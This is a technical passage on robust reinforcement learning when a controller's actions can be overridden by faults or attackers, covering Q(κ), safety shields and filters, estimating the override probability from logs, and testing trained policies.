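OFFER was tested on mountain car, a standard problem in which a weak car must rock back and forth to climb a hill. In 1% of episodes, the landscape was shifted and all penalties were 1,000 times larger. Averaged over 48 runs, OFFER did much better than the same policy gradient method without the adjusted sampling, at least when the agent had separate features for normal and rare episodes. The task is easier than loss of control in one respect, because the state includes whether the rare event is happening, while an agent facing overrides has to leave a margin before it knows whether one will come.

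The weights are also harder to manage when overrides can happen at any step, because the weights for each step multiply. Suppose an episode has 100 steps and the real override probability is 0.001 per step. If the simulator raises this to 0.05, only 0.6% of episodes contain no override, and each of these gets a weight of about 153. A typical episode with five overrides gets a weight below one millionth, so the result depends on a few episodes. Raising the probability to 0.01 is much safer, because an episode without an override then gets a weight of about 2.5 and an episode with one gets about 0.25.

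Q(κ) doesn't need these weights. Each entry in its table records what an action leads to, whoever chose it, and κ enters separately through the target. The designer can therefore execute harmful commands in a simulator as often as needed to estimate their values accurately, while keeping κ realistic. For tabular problems with a simulator, I expect this combination to beat both plain simulation and OFFER. OFFER remains useful where the policy is learned directly or where the designer doesn't know which rare events matter.

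### Why a neural network needed the adversary to act

Tessler and colleagues tried training without overrides in deep reinforcement learning. Their method, Action-Robust DDPG, normally executes an adversary's action some of the time. In this test, the actor alone controlled the robot, but the update still included the adversary's action. They hoped this would reduce bad actions during training and keep the benefit of the overrides. Most of the gain over ordinary DDPG remained when the update blended the adversary's action with the actor's, but the gain disappeared when the adversary's action replaced the actor's. They published the result only as a plot.

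The agents of Klima and colleagues also trained without attacks, yet they coped well when the attacks began. The difference probably comes from how much experience each agent had with harmful actions. An ε-greedy agent with four actions and ε = 0.1 tries each action at least once every 40 steps on average. DDPG explores by adding noise, so it mostly tries actions close to the actor's choice. If the actor chooses a torque of 0.8 and the adversary proposes −1, the memory may contain nothing like −1 in that state, so the critic's estimate is a guess. Training makes this worse by moving the adversary towards the actions that the critic rates lowest, including those rated too low by mistake. These estimates then enter every target with weight κ.

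Blending with α = 0.1 changes an action by at most 0.2, so the critic usually has data on similar actions. This would explain why only the version that replaces actions needed the adversary to act, but Tessler and colleagues did not test this explanation.

Overrides also put a robot into unusual positions, where it can practise recovering. Without overrides, the robot may never reach those positions, whereas an agent exploring a 48-cell board at random soon visits every cell.

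Much of the original gain may also have come from better exploration and had little to do with overrides. Tessler and colleagues conclude that replacement needs both the adversary's exploration and the changed update, but the experiment they describe removes only the exploration. Executing the adversary's actions while training with an ordinary DDPG target would show how much exploration achieves by itself.

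The two results therefore don't contradict each other, but the tabular result is a poor guide to neural networks. A designer who includes the override in a network's update should also add examples of harmful actions to its memory, from a simulator if necessary.

### Overriding the agent to protect it

If an agent has to train on real equipment, a person or another system can override its dangerous actions. García and Fernández describe methods in which a teacher steps in or the agent asks for help. The teacher can be a person or a simple controller and doesn't have to be an expert. In 2017, Saunders and colleagues had a person block catastrophic actions in Atari games until a classifier trained on that person's decisions took over.

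A shield does the same job automatically. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) distinguishes preemptive shields, which limit the agent's choices in advance, from post-posed shields, which replace an unsafe choice afterwards. According to the paper, a post-posed shield can force the agent into safe but inefficient behaviour in dangerous situations.

*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests preemptive shields on small boards where the agent can slip into lava. Before training, the software uses a model of the board to calculate the risk of every action in every state. It then removes the actions whose risk is above a set limit. With limits of 0.01 and 0.001, the agents earned high rewards early and had few accidents. An agent without a shield also reached a reasonable reward but kept having accidents throughout training.

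These shields need a model that already describes the danger. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead builds the shield from the agent's own experience and updates it during training. This brings back part of the original problem, because the agent sometimes has to try actions the shield would forbid in order to find out whether they are safe.

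In 2018, Dalal and colleagues introduced the *safety layer*, a final layer of the policy network that corrects unsafe actions. Markgraf and colleagues point out that, as with other projections, nothing in training pushes the network's unsafe proposals closer to the safe range. This is harmless while the layer is in place, but if it is removed, the policy might charge a battery at 9 kW when the safe limit is 5 kW.

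Other forms of protection have a similar effect. Whichever action is credited with the reward, the agent has no incentive to stop proposing a blocked action unless the designer adds a penalty or some other signal.

### Taking the protection away

Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, measured what happens when a safety filter is removed. In their main test, a simulated robot has to reach a goal on a flat surface without hitting walls or obstacles. The filter limits the robot's speed towards an obstacle to α times the distance between them. With α = 2 per second, a robot half a metre away could approach at no more than 1 metre per second. The filter makes the smallest change to the proposed velocity that satisfies this limit.

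They trained policies with the filter, with a penalty for proposals that break the limit or need correcting, with both, and with neither. They then tested each policy in 1,000 random environments:

| Training | Success with the filter | Success without the filter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | not reported | 51.4% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Penalty only | not reported | 91.9% |
| Filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |

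When the filter was removed, the policy that had trained only with it did worse than a policy that had trained without one. It had learned to head for the goal and let the filter steer around the obstacles.

The penalty accounts for nearly all of the improvement in the last column. The difference between 91.9% and 92.7% could be due to chance in a test of 1,000 environments. When Yang and colleagues added random disturbances to the robot's motion, the gap widened to 87.6% against 91.7%, which is harder to attribute to the choice of test environments. The filter's benefit was clearer during training, when it prevented collisions and sped up learning. This alone may justify using it for equipment that can't survive a crash.

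*Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* reports a more extreme failure, in which a team of robots trained through a filter with soft actor-critic (SAC), a widely used algorithm for continuous actions, collided in 98% of episodes after the filter was removed. The filter had led the critic to overvalue unsafe proposals. It had also kept the robots out of near-collisions, so they had no experience of escaping them.

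The proposed remedy is an algorithm that generates states in which robots are about to hit something, computes what the filter would do in each, and trains the policy to do the same. Nobody has to put a real robot in these states. Combined with learning only from executed actions, this method produced policies that had no collisions in 1,800 simulated episodes when each robot sensed only its surroundings. If every episode carried the same risk, that result would still be consistent with a collision in about one episode in 600, a high rate for a critical domain. When the robots could sense the whole scene, teams of three among four obstacles collided in 7% to 8% of episodes.

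The headline figure of 44% collisions overstates the gap between CBF-RL and the other method. Only 11% of the robots trained with CBF-RL reached their goals in that test, so training had largely failed. A fairer comparison is a team of three robots with two obstacles, where the robots control their acceleration and sense only their surroundings. Nearly all the robots reached their goals with either method, but the CBF-RL team collided in 22.7% of episodes, while the other team never collided. CBF-RL was designed for a single robot, and the two methods did about equally well with one robot that controls its velocity directly.

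For robots that control their velocity, the paper also proves that small errors don't build up. If a policy never exceeds the filter's speed limit by more than ν, it can cross the safety boundary by at most ν/α. With α = 2 per second and an excess of 0.1 metres per second, this is 5 centimetres, so a safety margin wider than that prevents a collision. Deriving a probability of collision from the training error also requires assuming that the invented states cover the situations the robots meet. As with Q(κ) and harmful actions, the agent doesn't need to experience the danger, but some source has to supply information about it.

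### Leaving the protection in place

An agent's dependence on a safety filter matters less if the filter stays in place after deployment. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that an agent trained and deployed with an ideal filter can still reach the best return available to any safe policy. This makes sense if the filter blocks only actions after which safety is no longer possible, because it then never overrides a safe policy.

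Two recent methods rely on this arrangement. *FAITH* (2026) leaves safety entirely to the filter, which is trained separately, and gives the agent no reward or penalty for it. The method keeps records of earlier unsafe and nearly unsafe events so that the filter stays accurate. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) calls it critical to use the same filter in training and deployment, because the agent then learns strategies that avoid unnecessary corrections.

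For loss of control, however, a permanent shield can leave the agent unprepared for an intruder who gets past it. Suppose a state has three permitted commands, worth −3, −5 and −5, and a fourth that would cause a blackout worth −100. The shield has always blocked the fourth command, so its entry is still zero. With κ = 0.1, Q(κ) chooses the best permitted command and takes −5 as the worst the intruder could do. It values the state at

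0.9 × (−3) + 0.1 × (−5) = −3.2

The correct value is −12.7. The controller would therefore enter this state far too readily, although its record in training would be spotless.

The model behind the shield can help correct this. If it predicts a 90% chance that the blocked command would cause the blackout, the designer can enter −90 in the table before training starts. The state is then worth −11.7, and the controller learns to avoid it without ever executing the command.

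## Setting the override probability and testing the policy

A designer who has an accurate value for every harmful command still has to choose κ. Klima and colleagues describe κ both as the probability of an attack, which the agent knows or can estimate, and as a robustness target that the designer picks. The designer can check κ against a log of past overrides only if it is meant as a probability, because a target is just the amount of protection the designer wants.

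### An estimate and a level of caution

Suppose the log contains one override per 1,000 steps, and the designer trains with κ = 0.05 to be safe. In the earlier choice between a ledge and a detour, the ledge is then valued at −16.97, although its real value is −3.29. The policy may still be acceptable, but −16.97 is no longer a forecast, and an operator who used it to decide whether to pay for a guard rail would greatly overestimate the benefit. Someone who mistook 0.05 for a measured rate might also add a second safety margin to it, or lower it after a year with few overrides.

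It is safer to estimate a range for κ first and then decide separately how much of that range to protect against. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* describes an uncertainty set as all the transition probabilities that are plausible given the data, and a range for κ defines such a set. The worst case is at the top of the range, so the designer plans with the upper limit and chooses how cautious to be by using, say, a 95% or a 99% limit.

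If the designer cares more about avoiding accidents than the rewards reflect, the accident penalty is the number to change, because raising the override probability κ distorts every forecast. A training setting that works well, like the best one on Hopper, is not an estimate of κ.

### Estimating κ from a log

With k overrides in n steps, the natural estimate is k/n, after correcting for overrides that happened to match the chosen action. If k is zero, the estimate is zero, which is a dangerous number to plan with. The designer can still calculate an upper limit. If overrides are independent, the probability of n clean steps is (1 − κ)ⁿ, and setting this to 5% gives

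κ ≈ 3/n

In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended that surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication use this rule when their sample is larger than 30.

The agent should switch from the ledge to the detour at κ ≈ 0.0105, so ruling out a κ that high takes about 285 steps without an override. If the log contains one override, the upper limit on κ rises to about 4.7/n, and the designer needs about 450 steps.

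For a controller that acts every five minutes, 285 steps is just under a day. The grid controller described earlier had a much smaller takeover probability of 0.0001 during the evening peak. Confirming that the probability is no higher would take 30,000 peak steps without a takeover, or about 21 months.

The limit depends on how reliably the log records overrides. When a medical trial reports no harmful events, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for them, and how many patients they followed for how long. Similarly, a controller that never compares its commands with what the equipment did will report no overrides, even if some occurred.

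### Why a clean log can mislead

The rule of three treats each step as a separate test, but a persistent attacker or a sticking switch produces overrides in clusters. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, study the same problem in software testing. Their model has two numbers: x, the overall probability of a failure, and λ, the probability that one failure directly follows another. The probability of n clean steps is

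(1 − x) [1 − (1 − λ)x / (1 − x)]ⁿ⁻¹

If x is 0.0105 and the steps are independent, the probability of seeing 285 clean steps in a row is 5%. If each loss of control lasts five steps on average, λ is 0.8 and that probability rises to 54%. The designer would then need about 1,400 clean steps for the same assurance, because there are only a fifth as many separate takeovers. With λ = 0.99, the probability of 285 clean steps would be 96%.

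Salako and Zhao also consider an assessor who thinks there is a 5% chance that the test results are positively correlated. They calculate the lowest confidence in the system's reliability that is consistent with the assessor's beliefs. As clean tests accumulate, this confidence rises and then falls towards zero. If tests were independent, a system with any fixed failure probability above zero would eventually fail one, so strong correlation is a better explanation for a very long clean record. In the most pessimistic case, only unreliable systems have strongly correlated results, which is why the confidence falls. Preliminary results suggest that the effect is much weaker if the assessor also allows some chance that the software has no faults at all.

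*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) finds that a test record without failures can give less confidence than one with failures. It also finds that assuming that the tests are independent sometimes makes almost no difference, so a designer has to check each case.

When overrides appear in the log, the designer can estimate their persistence directly. Suppose 10,000 steps contain four takeovers that last 20 steps in total. The probability of losing control is 4/9,980, or about 0.0004 per controlled step, and the probability of regaining it is 4/20 = 0.2 per overridden step. The share of overridden steps is 0.002, about five times the takeover probability.

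No amount of clean data can put an upper limit on the override probability κ for an attacker who waits. An intruder with access to a grid controller can do nothing for a year, then attack when a line is close to capacity. The log also covers only the states the controller visited. An agent that always takes the detour never collects evidence about the ledge, and collecting 285 clean steps there would take 95 walks along it. For attackers, κ is therefore mostly a target the designer chooses. Klima and colleagues justify it this way in their October 2018 paper, relying on experts who know what attacks to expect.

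### What a wrong κ costs

Suppose the designer assumes one value of κ in the ledge-and-detour example and the truth is another:

| Assumed κ | True κ | Route taken | Return | Best possible return | Loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.001 | 0.1 | Ledge | −29.54 | −6.67 | 22.9 |
| 0.1 | 0.001 | Detour | −6.01 | −3.29 | 2.7 |

An overly cautious agent can't lose much more than three points per run here, because the detour adds only three moves. If the agent isn't cautious enough, it risks a fall that loses 100 points, so the loss grows with the true κ.

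The asymmetry depends on the numbers in the example. If the detour took 20 moves, assuming an override probability of 0.001 when the truth is 0.1 would lose 7.3 points, and the opposite mistake would lose 16.7. The asymmetry also reverses if the detour stays at six moves but a fall loses only 20 points. A controller in a critical domain usually faces a trade-off closer to the original example, but an operator who has to halve a power line's capacity to gain a small margin may not.

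An error in the assumed κ does no harm unless it changes the policy. If the designer assumes 0.02 and the true value is 0.1, the agent still takes the detour. If the designer assumes 0.009 and the true value is 0.012, the agent wrongly takes the ledge but loses only 0.4 points, because the two routes are nearly tied. So before trying to estimate κ precisely, the designer should calculate the best policy for a range of values and find where it changes.

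If the designer can't tell whether κ is 0.001 or 0.1, they can use the two losses to choose. The detour is better on average if the chance that κ is 0.1 is more than about 11%. At that point, the average κ is 0.0115, close to the switching point. The mean of the designer's beliefs is therefore a good value to plan with here if the goal is to maximise the average return, while the most likely value, 0.001, would be a bad one.

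### Experiments with the wrong κ

Klima and colleagues tested the effect of a wrong κ in all three of their papers. They trained Q(κ) and Expected Sarsa(κ) with a fixed κ and then varied how often an attacker took over. In 2018, the attack probabilities ranged from 0.001 to 0.2.

| Test | Trained with | Where the κ methods led |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 × 10 puddle board, 2018 | κ = 0.01 | attack probabilities up to 0.05 |
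| | κ = 0.1 | 0.1 and 0.2 |
| 6 × 6 puddle board, October 2018 | κ = 0.01 | up to 0.05, for Q(κ) |
| | κ = 0.1 | 0.1 and above, for Q(κ) |
| 6 × 6 board without communication | κ = 0.01 | nowhere clearly: about equal to Expected Sarsa |
| | κ = 0.1 | Expected Sarsa(κ) beat all the baselines |
| Cliff board, 2019 | κ = 0.1 | similar to Sarsa, whose results varied widely |
| Puddle board, 2019 | κ = 0.1 | throughout the tested range |

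Klima and colleagues conclude from the first of these tests that the methods tolerate an inaccurate estimate "within some bounds". Those bounds are wide with κ = 0.01, where Q(κ) still performed best when attacks were ten times rarer or five times more common than assumed. With κ = 0.1, it no longer performed best when attacks were only half as common as assumed. This fits the calculation of how many moves the extra safety adds. On the smaller board, it added none with κ = 0.01 but two per episode with κ = 0.1.

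The 2019 test provides less evidence about large errors. Klima and colleagues chose fairly high attack probabilities, around 0.1, and claim robustness only to "small model errors". As in the tests with the correct κ, the baselines had no information about attacks, so the results show only whether a rough κ is better than none. To see how much the error worsens performance, a reader has to compare these results with those for the correct κ, which are in separate plots.

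These boards have at most 100 cells, and the agents were wrong only about the override probability. They correctly assumed that the attacker always chose the most harmful action for one controller. An error in the assumed override policy can matter as much as one in the probability. At the cliff edge, a designer who plans for random faults but faces an attacker underestimates the immediate danger by a factor of four, and could compensate by using a larger κ. But a jammed switch always gives the same command, which may be harmless in one state and disastrous in another, and no single κ can correct for an override policy that ignores this.

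### Methods that adapt to faults or adjust caution

Several recent methods estimate whether a fault is present now, rather than estimating κ. *FT-WBC* (2026) trains a network to estimate, from a legged robot's own sensors, the probability that each of its 12 leg joints has failed. For the first 3,000 training iterations, the controller receives the true fault labels because the early estimates are little better than guesses. *CAPABLE* (2026) infers a lasting fault in a robot arm from the results of earlier commands and adds a small correction to a pretrained policy's actions. Its tests include failures in joints that never failed in training.

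*Learning Families of Fixed-Wing Aircraft Control Policies with Hypernetwork-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the controller a description of any stuck rudder or aileron. It assumes a separate module can produce this description by comparing commanded and measured positions.

Such a diagnosis helps an agent that still controls its other joints. It can't help at a step where something replaces the whole action, and it comes too late for the agent to leave a margin before the first fault. But a utility could count diagnosed faults over time to estimate κ.

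Other methods adjust the level of caution. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Schott, Gherbi and colleagues, 2026) adapts the strength of simulated attacks to each state. Suppose the best return from a state is 10 without attacks and 0 under the strongest attack. If the parameter α is 0.3, the attack must stay weak enough for a well-adapted agent to earn at least 3. When the agent has to cross a narrow bridge, for example, this keeps the attack from making the task impossible. Schott and colleagues report that their method performs well across a wider range of disturbances than training with a fixed attack strength does. The method adjusts the size of disturbances but doesn't estimate how often they will occur.

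An agent can also adapt after deployment. *Beyond Worst-case Attacks* (2024) prepares a small set of policies and shifts between them according to the rewards they earn. A designer could do the same with policies trained for several values of κ. This works where failures are tolerable. In the ledge example with κ = 0.1, each trial of the less cautious policy has a 27% chance of ending in a fall.

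Outside reinforcement learning, *Calibrating Decision Robustness via Inverse Conformal Risk Control* (2025) weighs the reward lost to caution against how often the real outcome falls outside the range the decision was prepared for. *Learning Predictive Ambiguity Sets for Decision-Focused Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) learns how cautious to be in each situation and tests this on investment portfolios. Neither paper tests a controller whose actions can be overridden.

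In both methods, the level of caution is set by the radius of a set of possible outcomes or models. *Robust Markov Decision Processes on Continuous State Spaces* (2026) points out that it can be unclear how to choose such a radius, even for someone who knows how far a simulator's demand rate might be from the real one. The override probability κ is easier to choose because people can estimate it by counting overrides.

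### Testing the trained policy

The designer should fix the policy, switch off exploration and run these tests in a simulator:

1. Measure the return without overrides, and compare it with that of an ordinary policy.
2. Add worst-case overrides at the assumed κ. The average return should match the calculated value.
3. Repeat this for other values of κ, from a tenth of the assumed value to ten times as much.
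4. Replace the worst-case overrides with random ones, then with ones that last several steps.
5. Allow a single override at the worst possible moment, to represent an attacker who waits.

The table shows the results these tests would give for the ledge and the detour if the designer had assumed κ = 0.01. The random override pushes the agent off the ledge half the time and otherwise makes the intended move. On the detour, it wastes a step half the time.

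| Test | Ledge: average return | Ledge: runs with a fall | Detour: average return |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No overrides | −3.00 | 0% | −6.00 |
| Worst case, κ = 0.01 | −5.91 | 3.0% | −6.06 |
| Worst case, κ = 0.1 | −29.54 | 27.1% | −6.67 |
| Random, κ = 0.1 | −16.97 | 14.3% | −6.32 |
| Takeovers with probability 0.1, lasting five steps on average | −29.54 | 27.1% | −9.00 |
| One override at the worst moment | −102.00 | 100% | −7.00 |

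At the assumed κ, the ledge has the better average return, but 3% of its runs end in a fall, compared with none for the detour. The average return alone doesn't show this, so the designer should always report the frequency of severe failures next to it. Klima and colleagues do so in both 2018 papers, which plot how often the robot stepped into a puddle.

The average return over the worst few percent of runs is also useful. For the ledge at κ = 0.01, the average over the worst 5% is about −61. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) reports this average for the worst 1% and 5%, along with the single worst return. The choice of measure can affect a ranking. On Hopper, the defence SA-Reg has a better worst return than Radial (992 against 955), but Radial has a better average over the worst 5% (1,016 against 999). Both gaps are smaller than the reported variation,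 so neither ranking is reliable.

The rule of three also applies to tests. If none of 50,000 independent test episodes ends in a severe failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is about 6 per 100,000 episodes. To support a claim of fewer than one severe failure per million episodes, the designer would need three million episodes without a severe failure.

With neural networks, a badly trained attacker can make the policy look safer than it is. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that learned attacks are sensitive to their settings, so it tests each policy against a large and varied population of attackers and reports the lowest return across three types of attack. For overrides, the designer should likewise train several new attackers against the finished policy, since the attacker used in training may have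 missed the most harmful action.

*Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* (2025) shows why testing against only one kind of attacker isn't enough. Its attackers falsify rewards in a simple repeated-choice problem, and it scores each defence by the total reward lost. A defence trained against attackers that don't react to the agent lost 11.8 without attacks, 14.7 under random attacks and 14.1 under the kind it had trained for. A defence trained against adaptive attackers did worse in all three tests, losing between 16.7 and 21.4. But against an adaptive attacker, it lost 21.5, while the first defence lost 44.6.

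### Reading the results

An overcautious policy gets much less reward than an ordinary one when nothing goes wrong, and policies trained with a smaller κ outperform the overcautious policy at every plausible override rate. In an extreme case, it stops doing its task. Schott and colleagues show a small board where standard robust planning, with a large set of possible disturbances, avoids the path to the goal. A grid controller might leave its batteries idle and keep every line far below its limit. If κ is so high that every route is expected to end badly, the policy may instead appear reckless, as when the agent returns to the ledge.

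When a policy is not cautious enough, it performs well without overrides, but severe failures become common as soon as the test κ rises above the assumed κ. The designer should check whether most of these failures start with a single override in the same few states, as on the ledge. If so, the policy is entering states where one wrong action can cause a severe failure.

A wrong override model is harder to recognise, because the policy can pass every test that shares the model's assumptions. One sign is that retraining with a larger κ makes the policy slower without making it safer. Another is that the return in operation differs from the return the designer calculated, even though the override rate is as expected. The designer can also check the log. If 1% of steps are overridden independently, about 1% of overrides should be followed immediately by another. If 80% are, control stays lost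 for several steps, and the designer should add persistence to the model before changing κ. Overrides that keep repeating one command suggest a jammed device, and overrides that occur mainly when lines are heavily loaded suggest that someone is choosing when to override.
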